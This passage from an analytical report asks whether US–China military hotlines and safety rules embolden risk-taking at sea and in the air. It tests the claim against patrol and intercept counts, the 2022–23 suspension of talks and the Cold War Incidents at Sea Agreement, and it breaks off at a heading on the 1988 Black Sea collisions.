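Wang appears to worry mainly that the danger will get out of control. A Chinese strategist who believed that danger was usefully restraining the Americans would have little reason to ask for exact minimum distances, because they would protect American crews during the operations that Beijing most dislikes.

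Zhang Tuosheng, a veteran Chinese specialist on crisis management, is more emphatic. *加强危机管理是当前中美、中日安全关系的首要任务* ("Strengthening crisis management is the top priority in current China–US and China–Japan security relations"; Zhang, 2020), the Chinese original of his best-known article on the subject, calls crisis management a strategic task. Zhang writes that if it fails and friction leads to a military crisis, China and the United States will inevitably move towards full confrontation. He wants both sides to build better mechanisms and resume their defence dialogues.

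Others have called for specific measures. According to Rinaldi, the scholar Liu Mei has proposed a hotline between the two coast guards. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, called for high-level military exchanges to resume. Zhou Bo considered the 2014 rules only half of what was needed. An article on China-US Focus concedes that high-level hotlines have not worked well in crises, but recommends reviving military confidence-building measures, which it considers important for crisis prevention.

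Haenle, a former White House official, spoke to several Chinese security experts in the spring of 2021 and found them divided. Some saw value in military exchanges, but others had come to regard talks about operations as unwelcome because they legitimize the American presence. Some also thought that reducing uncertainty through contact would hinder the Chinese military's efforts to deter the United States. This group was growing more confident as Chinese missiles became better able to hit American ships and aircraft.

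It is hard to know which group has more influence. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow) contains three specialists' comments on translated articles by Zhang and two other Chinese scholars. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University doubts that top Chinese officers share the views of civilian academics. Sungmin Cho, of a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, notes that the articles at least passed the censors. Wuthnow's doubt applies equally to Hu's seat-belt analogy, because Hu is an academic too.

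### The American mirror image

Stokes and Cooper's worry about emboldening Beijing is mainly about the "gray zone", meaning pressure short of open war. They argue that Chinese leaders may take more risks of this kind if they feel more confident that the American military won't escalate. For example, a Chinese coast guard ship might block a neighbour's supply boat. The neighbour may be too weak to respond, and the United States may not want to risk a war over it.

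Stokes and Cooper support this by pointing to the agreements China had signed by 2020. Beijing had accepted mechanisms for avoiding a direct clash with the American military, but had resisted extending them to the coast guards or to its maritime militia, the nominally civilian boats that help enforce its claims. It had avoided comparable agreements with nearly all its neighbours. Stokes and Cooper also cite a press report that Beijing had told its officers not to fire the first shot in a crisis with the United States. They conclude that China's leaders want safeguards where they fear losing control of events, but are happy to exploit danger where they feel they can raise or lower tension as they please.

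Kardon (2025) describes a similar pattern in Chinese conduct. He writes that China has avoided confronting the United States directly and has instead pressured third parties, in ways that sideline American military power but could still start a US–China crisis.

Stokes and Cooper therefore advise Washington to seek new bilateral mechanisms only where they would restrain Beijing. Liu Mei's coast guard hotline would cover one of the gaps they identify, but it is unclear whether it would restrain Beijing. If it only helped the two coast guards calm things down after a collision, it would make risky behavior less dangerous without discouraging it. Rules against ramming or blocking other ships would come closer to restraining that behavior.

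The pattern they describe is good evidence of what China prefers but weak evidence that mechanisms change how it behaves, because China might press its neighbours just as hard without a hotline to Washington. The Chinese and American arguments are also in tension. If a hotline with Washington made it easier for Beijing to pressure its neighbours, Beijing should be eager to have one. Yet in 2023 Cooper himself told the *Washington Examiner* that Chinese officials see guardrails as good for the United States and bad for China. Both claims could be true if Beijing gains something from a hotline but thinks it loses more. They could also both be true if Chinese leaders have not noticed the advantage, but then it could hardly be emboldening them.

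Some American sceptics object to hotlines on other grounds. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* warned in 2022 that a new line would give false hope of settling disputes faster in a crisis.

Both sides reason from what a rival would gain from a crisis-management mechanism, and neither compares a state's behaviour before and after one was set up. Stokes and Cooper name no occasion when a mechanism led China to press a neighbour harder, and Hu, Wang and Crisis Group's interviewees name no patrol that Washington ordered because it had a hotline.

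### Why calls go unanswered

American writers often use the seat-belt objection, that hotlines encourage risk-taking, to explain why China leaves calls unanswered. If Beijing ignores calls in order to keep American patrols dangerous, it should be less willing to talk after incidents involving those patrols than at other times.

Beijing's silence has several rival explanations. It may be a way to show anger or extract concessions. Chinese officials may have nothing to say until the leadership has reached a collective decision. They may think that whoever opens the conversation accepts the blame. Or Beijing may want to keep American commanders unsure of what will happen in a crisis.

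After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military contacts, and Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until about a week later, when Clinton apologised. Anger and a desire for leverage explain China's behaviour much better than a fear of emboldening American pilots, because the bombing had nothing to do with patrols near China and a quick answer from Jiang would hardly have made reconnaissance flights safer. The leadership may also have needed time to agree on a response, but a week is a long time to decide whether to hear an apology.

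The best example supporting the objection is the collision of April 2001, when an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter hit each other near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For twelve hours the Chinese government left most of the US embassy's calls unanswered, and the officials who did answer gave no information. In a Chinese-language article that Rinaldi translates, Wang writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve" and to apply pressure. But Wang adds that the aim is to prevent accidental escalation, so even by this account China does not stay silent to keep the seas dangerous.

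Slow decision-making could also explain these facts. China issued its first public statement at about the time of its first meeting with American diplomats, so it had probably settled its position before it was willing to talk. Neither government used the presidential hotline, so the silence was not only China's. The two governments then argued largely about blame. China demanded an apology, and the United States eventually wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but did not apologise for the collision. China released the crew after 11 days and returned the plane three months later.

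Americans who have used the military channels describe delay more often than outright refusal. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that the phone "just rang" and that the two militaries talked about 24 hours later. Haenle, who was on the National Security Council staff that year, remembers direct talks with the Chinese military as a success because they helped resolve the harassment of the surveillance ship *Impeccable*, apparently the same incident. Both accounts can be right, since the talks came too late to help the crew in the first hours but soon enough to stop the quarrel from growing.

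David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese officials are afraid to speak without the Communist Party's approval. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. Such an official would stay silent whatever Beijing thought about American patrols.

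In October 2020 China took the calls about a rumoured American attack on its Spratly outposts. The rumours had spread since July, when the two governments closed consulates in Houston and Chengdu and Washington formally rejected China's claims to offshore resources across the South China Sea. A retired Chinese officer had argued in a popular article that President Trump was "very likely" to provoke a conflict there to win re-election. Chinese forces held large drills and raised their readiness. Unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars helped convey China's concern to Washington. After the American denials, a Chinese defence spokesperson said publicly on 29 October that the United States did not intend to create a military crisis.

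This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping the Americans nervous, but in this case the Chinese were nervous themselves. Rinaldi infers that Beijing answers when it fears escalation, and that its silence means it sees no immediate threat. Chinese experts similarly told Crisis Group that Beijing would pick up in a "real crisis". This rule fits October 2020, but relying on it would be risky, because in a new crisis an unanswered phone could mean that Chinese leaders are calm, or that they are still arguing about what to do.

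The roles were reversed in the balloon episode of February 2023, when the intruding craft was Chinese. Five days after Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined Austin's call, the Chinese Defence Ministry said he had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had violated international norms. The seat-belt objection explains this case badly, because refusing to discuss a Chinese balloon does little to make American reconnaissance more dangerous. The ministry's stated reason was displeasure with American conduct, and Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators that week that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States.

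Concern about blame also does little to explain these refusals. Crisis Group reports that Chinese officials may see making the first call as an admission of responsibility, but in 1999, 2001 and 2023 the Americans had already called and the Chinese only had to answer.

Campbell's explanation accounts for more of the record. In Foreign Affairs he argues that Chinese leaders prefer ambiguity because they believe it deters the United States and leaves them free to choose their response in a crisis. If he is right, even refusing the call about the balloon was useful to Beijing, since it reminded American commanders not to count on the line. This resembles the seat-belt objection, because in both accounts Beijing thinks uncertainty discourages American operations. The weakness of Campbell's explanation is that it could fit almost any unanswered call.

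Some Chinese writing about crises supports the idea that crisis-management mechanisms encourage risk-taking. In a 2018 article, Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University wrote, "Crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." Zhang Tuosheng, who supports better mechanisms, nonetheless described the aim in 2011 as "fighting without breaking". Both men considered China's 1995 and 1996 missile tests near Taiwan a success. Amanda Hsiao of Crisis Group and her colleagues conclude that raising the sense of risk is one of Beijing's normal tools, and that this is why it has little interest in making American operations safer.

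China's hotlines with India help to separate these explanations. At least six lines run along the disputed border, and battalion and brigade commanders can use them to call each other at once. According to Rinaldi, these are the only Chinese military hotlines without the 48-hour procedure. Beijing can evidently let fairly junior officers talk to foreigners when it wants to, so centralised decision-making can't be the only reason the line with the US is slow. Local scuffles are easier to delegate than a crisis with Washington, but the two armies are also equally exposed on that border, so a quick call protects Chinese soldiers as much as Indian ones.

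The US–China space hotline is similar. Both countries have satellites to lose. Zhao told Mishra that American operators can use the hotline to warn their Chinese counterparts of an imminent collision without going through the foreign ministry or the embassy.

Vietnam and the Philippines both dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and both are much weaker than China. China agreed to a hotline between Vietnam's navy and its own Southern Theatre Command when relations with Vietnam were good. In August 2023, when relations with the Philippines were strained, China did not respond on the existing line between them. If China feared that hotlines would embolden rival claimants, it would have had a reason to refuse both countries. China's line to Taiwan followed a similar pattern. The two sides set it up in 2015 under a Taiwanese president friendly to Beijing, and China suspended it in 2016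 when a less friendly one took office.

The state of relations better predicts whether China will answer a call on a given day, while the seat-belt objection better explains which agreements China wants. Beijing accepts fast, practical lines where its own forces share the danger, but keeps the rules vague where they would mostly protect American crews. Even there, it has found uses for a hotline. The Pentagon reported two high-level calls on the Defense Telephone Link in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020. Stokes and Cooper mention that the Chinese military itself requested an earlier call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea.

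## Records of US and Chinese military encounters

Strategists in Beijing and Washington rarely name a patrol that a hotline encouraged, but the patrols can be tracked through public records. The US Navy announces many of its passages, reconnaissance planes broadcast their positions, and each military publicly complains about the other's crews. If crisis-management mechanisms change how much risk the two states accept, yearly counts of patrols and complaints should change too.

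### What each claim predicts

If mechanisms embolden the United States, American operations near China should rise after the agreements of 1998, 2008 and 2014. They should fall after August 2022, when Beijing cut off most military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and rise again after November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks. The claim that mechanisms serve as an excuse predicts the same fall and recovery, because Washington would have lacked that excuse while the talks were suspended. The recovery would be the most important evidence, since a fall alone could be part of a longer decline with some other cause.

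If the American version of the objection is right, China should likewise ease its pressure on its neighbours while the channels are closed. People who think the mechanisms work expect dangerous encounters to become more common in those months.

The first two dates are hard to test. The US Pacific Fleet's figures for Taiwan Strait transits start only in 2007, according to Power's *US warships made 92 trips through the Taiwan Strait since 2007*. Campbell reports in *Foreign Affairs* that by the mid-1990s Chinese officials were complaining repeatedly about reconnaissance planes close to their airspace, which suggests that American activity was already growing before the 1998 agreements.

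The timing of the 2008 agreement on the Defense Telephone Link looks like a better fit for the idea that hotlines encourage risk-taking. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing think tank, dates the growth of American activity in those waters from 2009. But the two sides hardly used the link in its early years, so it can't have given American commanders much confidence, and transits didn't reach ten a year until 2012 at the earliest.

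### American operations since 2012

In a freedom of navigation operation near China, an American warship usually sails within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese-held reef or through the waters China claims around the Paracel Islands. In a Taiwan Strait transit, an American warship sails between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland. The Navy usually publicises both because they also serve as political signals. Reconnaissance flights mainly collect intelligence, and outsiders have to identify them on their own.

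The table below uses the US Navy's count of passages for 2012 to 2020, from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Strategic Competition in South and East China Seas* (2022). Later figures come from press reports and SCSPI, which also counts reconnaissance flights by tracking the position signals that aircraft transmit. SCSPI's full Chinese-language report, *2025年美军南海军事活动不完全报告* (2026), estimates that these signals reveal about 70 per cent of actual flights. SCSPI's director, Hu Bo, compared a code of conduct to seat belts for speeders, so the organisation has little reason to understate US activity.

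| Year | Freedom of navigation operations, South China Sea | Taiwan Strait transits by ships | Reconnaissance flights, South China Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5 | 9 | – |
| 2013 | 2 | 12 | – |
| 2014 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 2015 | 2 | 1 (disputed) | – |
| 2016 | 3 | 12 | – |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | – |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 | – |
| 2019 | 7 | 9 | – |
| 2020 | 8 | 13 | nearly 1,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 2022 | 4 | 9 | about 1,000 |
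| 2023 | at least 3 | 6 | about 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2 | 5 | about 1,000 |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | about 1,200 |
| 2026, to August | – | 1 | – |

The counts sometimes differ. An Associated Press report in The Independent, also based on Navy data, gives ten freedom of navigation operations for both 2019 and 2020. For 2020, SCSPI counted 15 transits and the Navy counted 13. Power reports at least ten transits for 2015, so the single transit in the Navy's paper may be a misprint. The totals are more consistent. Breaking Defense's *America is sailing through the Taiwan Strait less. Does it matter?* (2026), by two researchers from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, counts 28 transits in President Trump's first term and 32 under Biden. The yearly figures in the table add up to the same totals.

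The US Navy ran an average of 3.3 freedom of navigation operations a year from 2012 to 2014 and 5.2 a year from 2015 to 2020, after the 2014 rules of behaviour were agreed. Taken alone, this increase would support the emboldenment claim, but the number hardly changed in the first two years after the agreement. It doubled in 2017, Trump's first year in office, when transits fell from 12 to 3.

That combination fits poorly with the idea that the rules emboldened the Navy. The rules may not apply close to disputed reefs, so a warship in the middle of the Taiwan Strait has a clearer claim to their protection than one passing a reef. If the rules had made commanders bolder, transits of the strait should have increased before passages near reefs did.

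The Trump administration had its own reasons for the increase. Beijing had built artificial islands in the Spratlys and put missiles and radar on them, which gave Washington more to challenge. Vic Mercado, a former assistant secretary of defense, told International Crisis Group, "If we are not operating in their space, we are ceding to their claims." Crisis Group reports that officials weighed the operational risks of a larger presence and thought them small compared with the strategic risks of staying away. On that account, the administration seems to resemble the determined state in the worked example, for which a channel makes escalation less likely overall. But officials would naturally describe their own policy that way.

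The relationship between contact and operations depends on which kind of contact is counted. Military exchanges of all kinds fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Trump, as Haenle notes, while operations became more frequent. But high-level calls on the Defense Telephone Link rose between 2017 and 2020, almost in step with the transits. Tension probably led to both the calls and the transits, as it did during the attack scare of late 2020, so their parallel rise is weak evidence that the hotline encouraged the Navy.

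Reconnaissance flights are the clearest evidence of what planners respond to. The number of American flights seems to depend mostly on what there is to watch and where the planes can take off, and much less on how safe the crews feel or on fear of escalation. In November 2025 China's new aircraft carrier *Fujian* left its base at Sanya for its first training voyage since entering service. SCSPI recorded about five American reconnaissance flights a day from 16 to 20 November, and November was the busiest month of the year. Flights also increase when American carrier groups are in the area. Flights from bases in the Philippines rose from nearly 300 in 2024 to about 450 in 2025, which accounts for most of the growth in the total.

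### Chinese interceptions

Most figures on Chinese conduct come from American officials, who have counted different things at different times. WRAL's *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China*, a 2018 CNN story, reports the Pacific Fleet's count since 2016 and identifies 2017 as the worst year. In at least three of the 2017 encounters, Chinese fighters flew dangerously close to American surveillance planes. In May 2020, a Pentagon official reported at least nine "concerning" air incidents over the South China Sea since mid-March.

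In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years since autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300.

Taken at face value, these figures imply a rise from about one incident every two months to more than seven a month. Some of that growth must come from the change in labels. The first count included ships and covered only conduct that the Navy called unsafe or unprofessional, while "coercive and risky" is a looser description. The Pentagon's comparison with its own figures for the earlier decade is better evidence that Chinese pilots became more aggressive.

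The surge doesn't closely match the times when the mechanisms were in use or suspended. The nine incidents of spring 2020 happened in the year when the two militaries used the Defense Telephone Link most. The period with 180 intercepts began almost a year before Beijing suspended talks, so the suspension can't have started it. *Memorandum on Reducing the Risk of U.S.-China Conflict in Maritime East Asia* (Kardon, 2025) describes unsafe Chinese intercepts as alarmingly frequent since the 2001 collision. That period includes the telephone link, the rules of behaviour and several suspensions.

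Political tension could create a misleading link between cancelled talks and dangerous encounters, as an episode in 2018 shows. That September, Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese military for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing called off a meeting between the two joint staffs. On 30 September a Chinese warship steamed at the American destroyer *Decatur* near Gaven Reef, in the Spratlys, and passed within 41 metres before the *Decatur* turned away. The dispute over sanctions could have led to both the cancellation and the near collision, so their timing is weak evidence that talks keep crews safe. The meeting also would not have included the people steering the ship.

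The record around Taiwan also doesn't support the claim that open channels with Washington encourage Chinese pressure. If they did, the pressure should have eased when Beijing closed them in August 2022, but it kept growing, both then and after they reopened. China sent about 1,700 warplanes into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2022, nearly double the number in 2021, according to Taipei Times (2023). Such a zone extends beyond a country's own airspace, and approaching aircraft are asked to identify themselves there. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, quoted by Breaking Defense, found that Chinese activity around Taiwan had set a new high each year.

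### The suspension of 2022 and 2023

The suspension is the closest thing in this record to a natural experiment, because it reduced communication between the two militaries while they kept meeting in the same waters. For about 15 months, Beijing held no talks between theatre commanders and no annual maritime consultations, and its defence minister refused the American call about the balloon.

The American figures only partly fit the Chinese critics' argument. Transits fell from 12 in 2021 to 9 in 2022 and 6 in 2023, and freedom of navigation operations and reconnaissance flights also declined from their 2021 levels. But transits had already peaked in 2020, and instead of recovering as expected when the talks resumed, they fell to 5 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The Navy declared only one in the first eight months of 2026. American and Chinese officers held maritime safety meetings in April and November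 2025 and in May 2026, so they were meeting regularly during the quietest period for transits.

The trend for patrol aircraft differed from that for ships. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2025) counts three flights through the Taiwan Strait by US Navy P-8A submarine-hunting planes in each of 2021 and 2022. There were five in 2023, when the channels were closed for most of the year, and four in 2024, after they had reopened. These flights therefore don't show that losing contact made American commanders more cautious.

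SCSPI wrote in the same report that the United States had shown "greater risk-control awareness" in 2024 by flying fewer provocative reconnaissance missions. The total number of flights stayed at about 1,000, so the change was in how the Americans flew. Hu's own organisation therefore thought American aircrews were behaving more carefully in the first full year after the channels reopened. This is a small piece of evidence against his seat-belt comparison, which would suggest the opposite.

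Taken alone, other figures for 2024 could support the claim that restored crisis-management mechanisms emboldened the United States. American bombers flew 56 sorties in the western Pacific, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Carrier groups entered the South China Sea eight times, up from six, and surveillance and survey ships spent a combined 706 days there, well above the year before.

The figures for the following year remove most of that impression. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) records a fall to 13 bomber sorties and 197 ship-days in 2025, though carrier visits rose again to nine. The channels were still open. SCSPI's Chinese text attributes the drop in ship-days to old ships, noting that five surveillance vessels were in port at Yokosuka at once in March 2025. It attributes the decline in transits to trade talks with Beijing, Trump's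 "America First" policy and military demands in the Middle East. These are SCSPI's guesses about American motives, but they are at least as plausible as a change in how safe commanders felt.

The near misses of 2023 seem to offer more support for the mechanisms. On 3 June the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* was passing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian frigate, the *Montreal*, when a Chinese destroyer overtook it and cut across its bow at 150 yards, forcing it to slow down to avoid a collision. The Chinese crew ignored repeated radio calls. On the night of 24 October a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. Both incidents happened during the suspension, and in 2024 Pentagon officials said that dangerous intercepts had become less common since the two presidents met.

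This pattern would fit if talking made encounters safer, but it would also fit if the presidents' meeting improved relations and Chinese commanders then told their pilots to keep their distance. The restored talks and the better flying could both have come from the same decision in Beijing. The crew that cut across the *Chung-Hoon*'s bow had a working radio and didn't answer it, so a lack of channels was probably not the problem that day.

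The numbers are also very small. If the Navy's true average were six transits a year throughout, with random timing, the yearly count would still fall outside the range of four to eight about three years in ten. The Navy doesn't schedule transits at random, but a storm, a broken engine or a visiting dignitary can easily move one from December to January. A difference of two or three transits between one year and the next is too small to support a theory. The suspension also began in August 2022 and ended in November 2023, so the totals for both years include months with and without talks.

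The suspension also left the 2014 rules in force, and ships and aircraft could still call each other by radio. The channels Beijing suspended had already been working badly. According to Crisis Group, the two defence ministries had no leader-level contact between August 2020 and April 2022, so contact at that level had been restored for only about four months when Beijing cut it off again. American officers who already expected their calls to go unanswered had little protection to lose, so a test like this one could easily miss an emboldening effect.

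The earlier period when the two defence chiefs weren't talking also provides a rough test, with mixed results. Close reconnaissance, the operation Beijing complains about most often, became more frequent. SCSPI counted about 200 more reconnaissance flights in 2021 than in 2020. In April 2021 a Chinese defence spokesperson said that activity by American surveillance aircraft around China had risen by more than 40 per cent from a year earlier, and activity by warships by more than 20 per cent. Transits stayed almost level, and freedom of navigation operations fell from eight to five, using the Navy's figures for 2020. The change of US president in the middle of this period could explain much of this.

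Declining public counts may also miss some activity. The US Navy didn't announce that the American destroyer *Higgins* and the British frigate *Richmond* passed through the Taiwan Strait in September 2025, and a Pentagon official confirmed it only later. Heritage's researchers think such unannounced transits could account for some of the decline. If so, the figures since 2025 partly reflect how much Washington wants to disclose while it negotiates with Beijing. An unannounced transit carries the same risk of collision as an announced one, so announcing fewer transits would make the fall in risk-taking look larger than it was.

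### Whether the 2014 rules made encounters safer

Some American and Chinese experts told Crisis Group that the mechanisms are one reason encounters at sea and in the air have become more professional over the past two decades. They said regular contact taught Chinese crews the procedures that other navies and air forces use. Experts on both sides also said that most encounters are safe. Crisis Group wrote in 2022 that the two countries had gone more than 20 years without another major incident like the 2001 collision.

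If these experts are right, crisis-management mechanisms have at least made encounters safer. But their evidence is mostly personal experience, and they also offer another explanation, that crews who have met for decades know what to expect from one another. An improvement over two decades would also have begun long before 2014, so the rules of that year can't explain all of it.

The published figures are little help here because they count dangerous encounters but not all encounters. The 18 incidents between 2016 and 2018 came soon after the rules took effect, but American ships were also challenging Chinese claims more often by then. If total encounters doubled and dangerous ones rose by half, a smaller share of encounters would have been dangerous, even though the number of incidents rose. Haenle makes a related point about crisis talks, that the incidents officers settle quietly never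 reach the newspapers.

In the worst period, from the autumn of 2021 to the autumn of 2023, SCSPI detected about 2,000 American reconnaissance missions over the South China Sea. Even if all of the roughly 180 risky intercepts the Pentagon counted had involved those missions, that would be about one flight in eleven. The true share was probably lower, because SCSPI misses some flights and the Pentagon's count covered a wider area. The Pentagon's total, though alarming, is therefore consistent with the experts' impression that most encounters are safe. Still, at a rate of one in eleven, a commander who sent up a plane every day could expect nearly three risky intercepts a month.

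The rules leave "safe" largely undefined. They tell crews to keep a safe distance and list things to consider, such as visibility and traffic, but set no minimum. The 2015 supplement on air encounters asks pilots to follow some of the procedures only as far as their mission allows. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, told Crisis Group that a fast, close intercept might be safe with an experienced pilot and unsafe with a novice. The vagueness also leaves room for politics, and Crisis Group says American officials sometimes call Chinese crews unprofessional to look tough at home. A rise in the number of recorded unsafe encounters could therefore reflect worse flying or a greater readiness in Washington to complain.

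The annual consultations could have narrowed these differences. Haenle says the two militaries met regularly to review unsafe incidents until at least 2019, but the meetings often turned into arguments about whether China could raise its wider security concerns. In December 2020 a dispute over the agenda kept the two sides from meeting.

The wording of the rules has stayed the same since 2015, but risky intercepts by Chinese pilots surged after the autumn of 2021, and American officials reported a decline in 2024. The instructions that pilots received from their superiors most likely changed instead. Hu seems to have expected this, writing in a 2021 article quoted by Crisis Group that putting the rules into practice requires a "positive political atmosphere".

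## Evidence from the Cold War and from India and Pakistan

Chinese and American crews seem to follow their safety rules best when relations are good. The American and Soviet navies kept a similar agreement working through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostile early 1980s, so their record is a longer and harder test of whether such rules encourage risk-taking. India and Pakistan allow a test of a different version of the claim, because the United States has helped to end several of their crises. A state that expects an outsider to step in is much more like an insured customer than a state with only a hotline is.

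### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s Soviet ships harassed American carriers by cutting across their path, aiming weapons at them and blinding their crews with searchlights. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", as the historian David Winkler recounts in *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996). In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet destroyers on two consecutive days. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested letting American captains open fire in such cases.

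Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. During the negotiations, a Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had given command of its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties and worried about their maturity and seamanship. If he was being candid, the Soviets wanted rules partly because they didn't trust their own crews. A navy worried about its own crews has little reason to keep encounters dangerous to restrain its rival.

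The American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Pedrozo (2012) summarises its rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid risk of collision, and must keep clear of ships launching aircraft or refuelling. Ships spying on others may not endanger them. The agreement bans mock attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge and dropping objects near ships. Each side must warn sailors and pilots before doing anything dangerous on the high seas.

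The Soviets also wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, partly because these would have made it harder to collect intelligence, so the agreement made close surveillance safer without requiring either side to keep further away. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, concludes that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". This is close to the complaint that such agreements give seat belts to speeders, although two navies can keep confronting each other without doing so more often.

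Officers from the US and Soviet navies met every year to go through their complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet crews of eight violations around the *Harlan County*, a US landing ship sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting, but a legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach of the agreement, and that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

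The meetings seem to have changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". He added that after the Soviets complained, American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. The sessions were private, which probably helped. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promise to punish the pilot.

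Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. His numbers come from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and the original count was evidently American. Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, which did much to establish the agreement's reputation, also found that serious incidents had become rarer. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's review *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters, apparently for the whole period from 1945 to 1972. A navy logging 100 incidents a year must have used a much looser definition.

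Like the Pentagon's figures on Chinese intercepts, these counts leave out the encounters that went well. But even if the agreement had emboldened the two navies enough to double their encounters, each encounter would have become 80 per cent safer. That gain in safety would have far outweighed the increase in encounters, as it does for the determined state in the worked example.

The missing Soviet view is a more serious gap. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, points out that the book uses almost no Russian sources. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether Soviet officers also thought the encounters had become safer, or whether they had been using incidents to send deliberate signals.

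### Did either navy become bolder?

The Soviet Navy did become more ambitious after 1972. In the same 1996 collection, Mary Glantz counts 37 articles on naval subjects in the Soviet general staff's closed journal over about eight years from 1972, compared with 33 in the previous fourteen. By the end of 1975, the journal's writers were discussing a fleet with missions worldwide. Glantz attributes the change to America's failure in Vietnam, which made the Soviets think their rival was weak, although the timing also fits the claim that crisis-management mechanisms embolden states.

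The first big test of the rules came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support their allies. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. Both governments would very likely have sent ships to support their allies even if they hadn't signed an agreement on ship handling the year before.

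The best case for emboldenment is the US Navy's conduct in the early 1980s. In March 1981 President Reagan authorised it to operate near the Soviet coast in places where American warships had never been. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a CIA study, describes what followed. That August and September, 83 American and allied ships passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain undetected by keeping radio silence, jamming radars and sending out false signals. American fighters practised attacking Soviet planes that were refuelling in the air. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, where the Soviets had important bases.

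In April and May 1983, forty ships in the Pacific, including three carrier groups, came within 720 kilometres of Kamchatka. US Navy planes made a mock bombing run over a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The State Department rejected the Soviet protest, but American officials thought a plane "probably did pass over" territory the Soviets claimed, according to records described by the National Security Archive (2018).

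The agreement plausibly made such operations easier. Carriers are vulnerable while they launch and recover aircraft, and before 1972 Soviet ships often got in their way. The rules against this favored the United States, which relied more on carriers. Lehman praised the agreement in 1983, while he was building up the fleet to nearly 600 ships. Soviet leaders could reasonably have shared the Chinese complaint that safety rules mainly benefit American forces.

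But the Navy waited nine years after the agreement to begin these exercises, and there are better explanations for them. Fischer writes that the first probes were meant to deter Moscow from using force in Poland. Later ones were a response to larger Soviet exercises and a way to find gaps in Soviet warning systems. The United States had also flown similar missions around the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, when it had no such agreement. And the mock attack on the refuelling planes appears to have broken the 1972 rules, which an American commander counting on them for protection would have had good reason to follow.

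Fischer does give one clear example of danger limiting American operations. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane. The next year, after a Defense Department study found that the risk outweighed the gain, the United States stopped provoking air defences by flying into foreign airspace. So planners do sometimes weigh risk in the way the emboldenment claim requires. However, the flights were already worth less because satellites had taken over much of their work. The danger was also that someone would shoot the plane down on purpose, which a hotline or a rule about safe distances would have done little to prevent.

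### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

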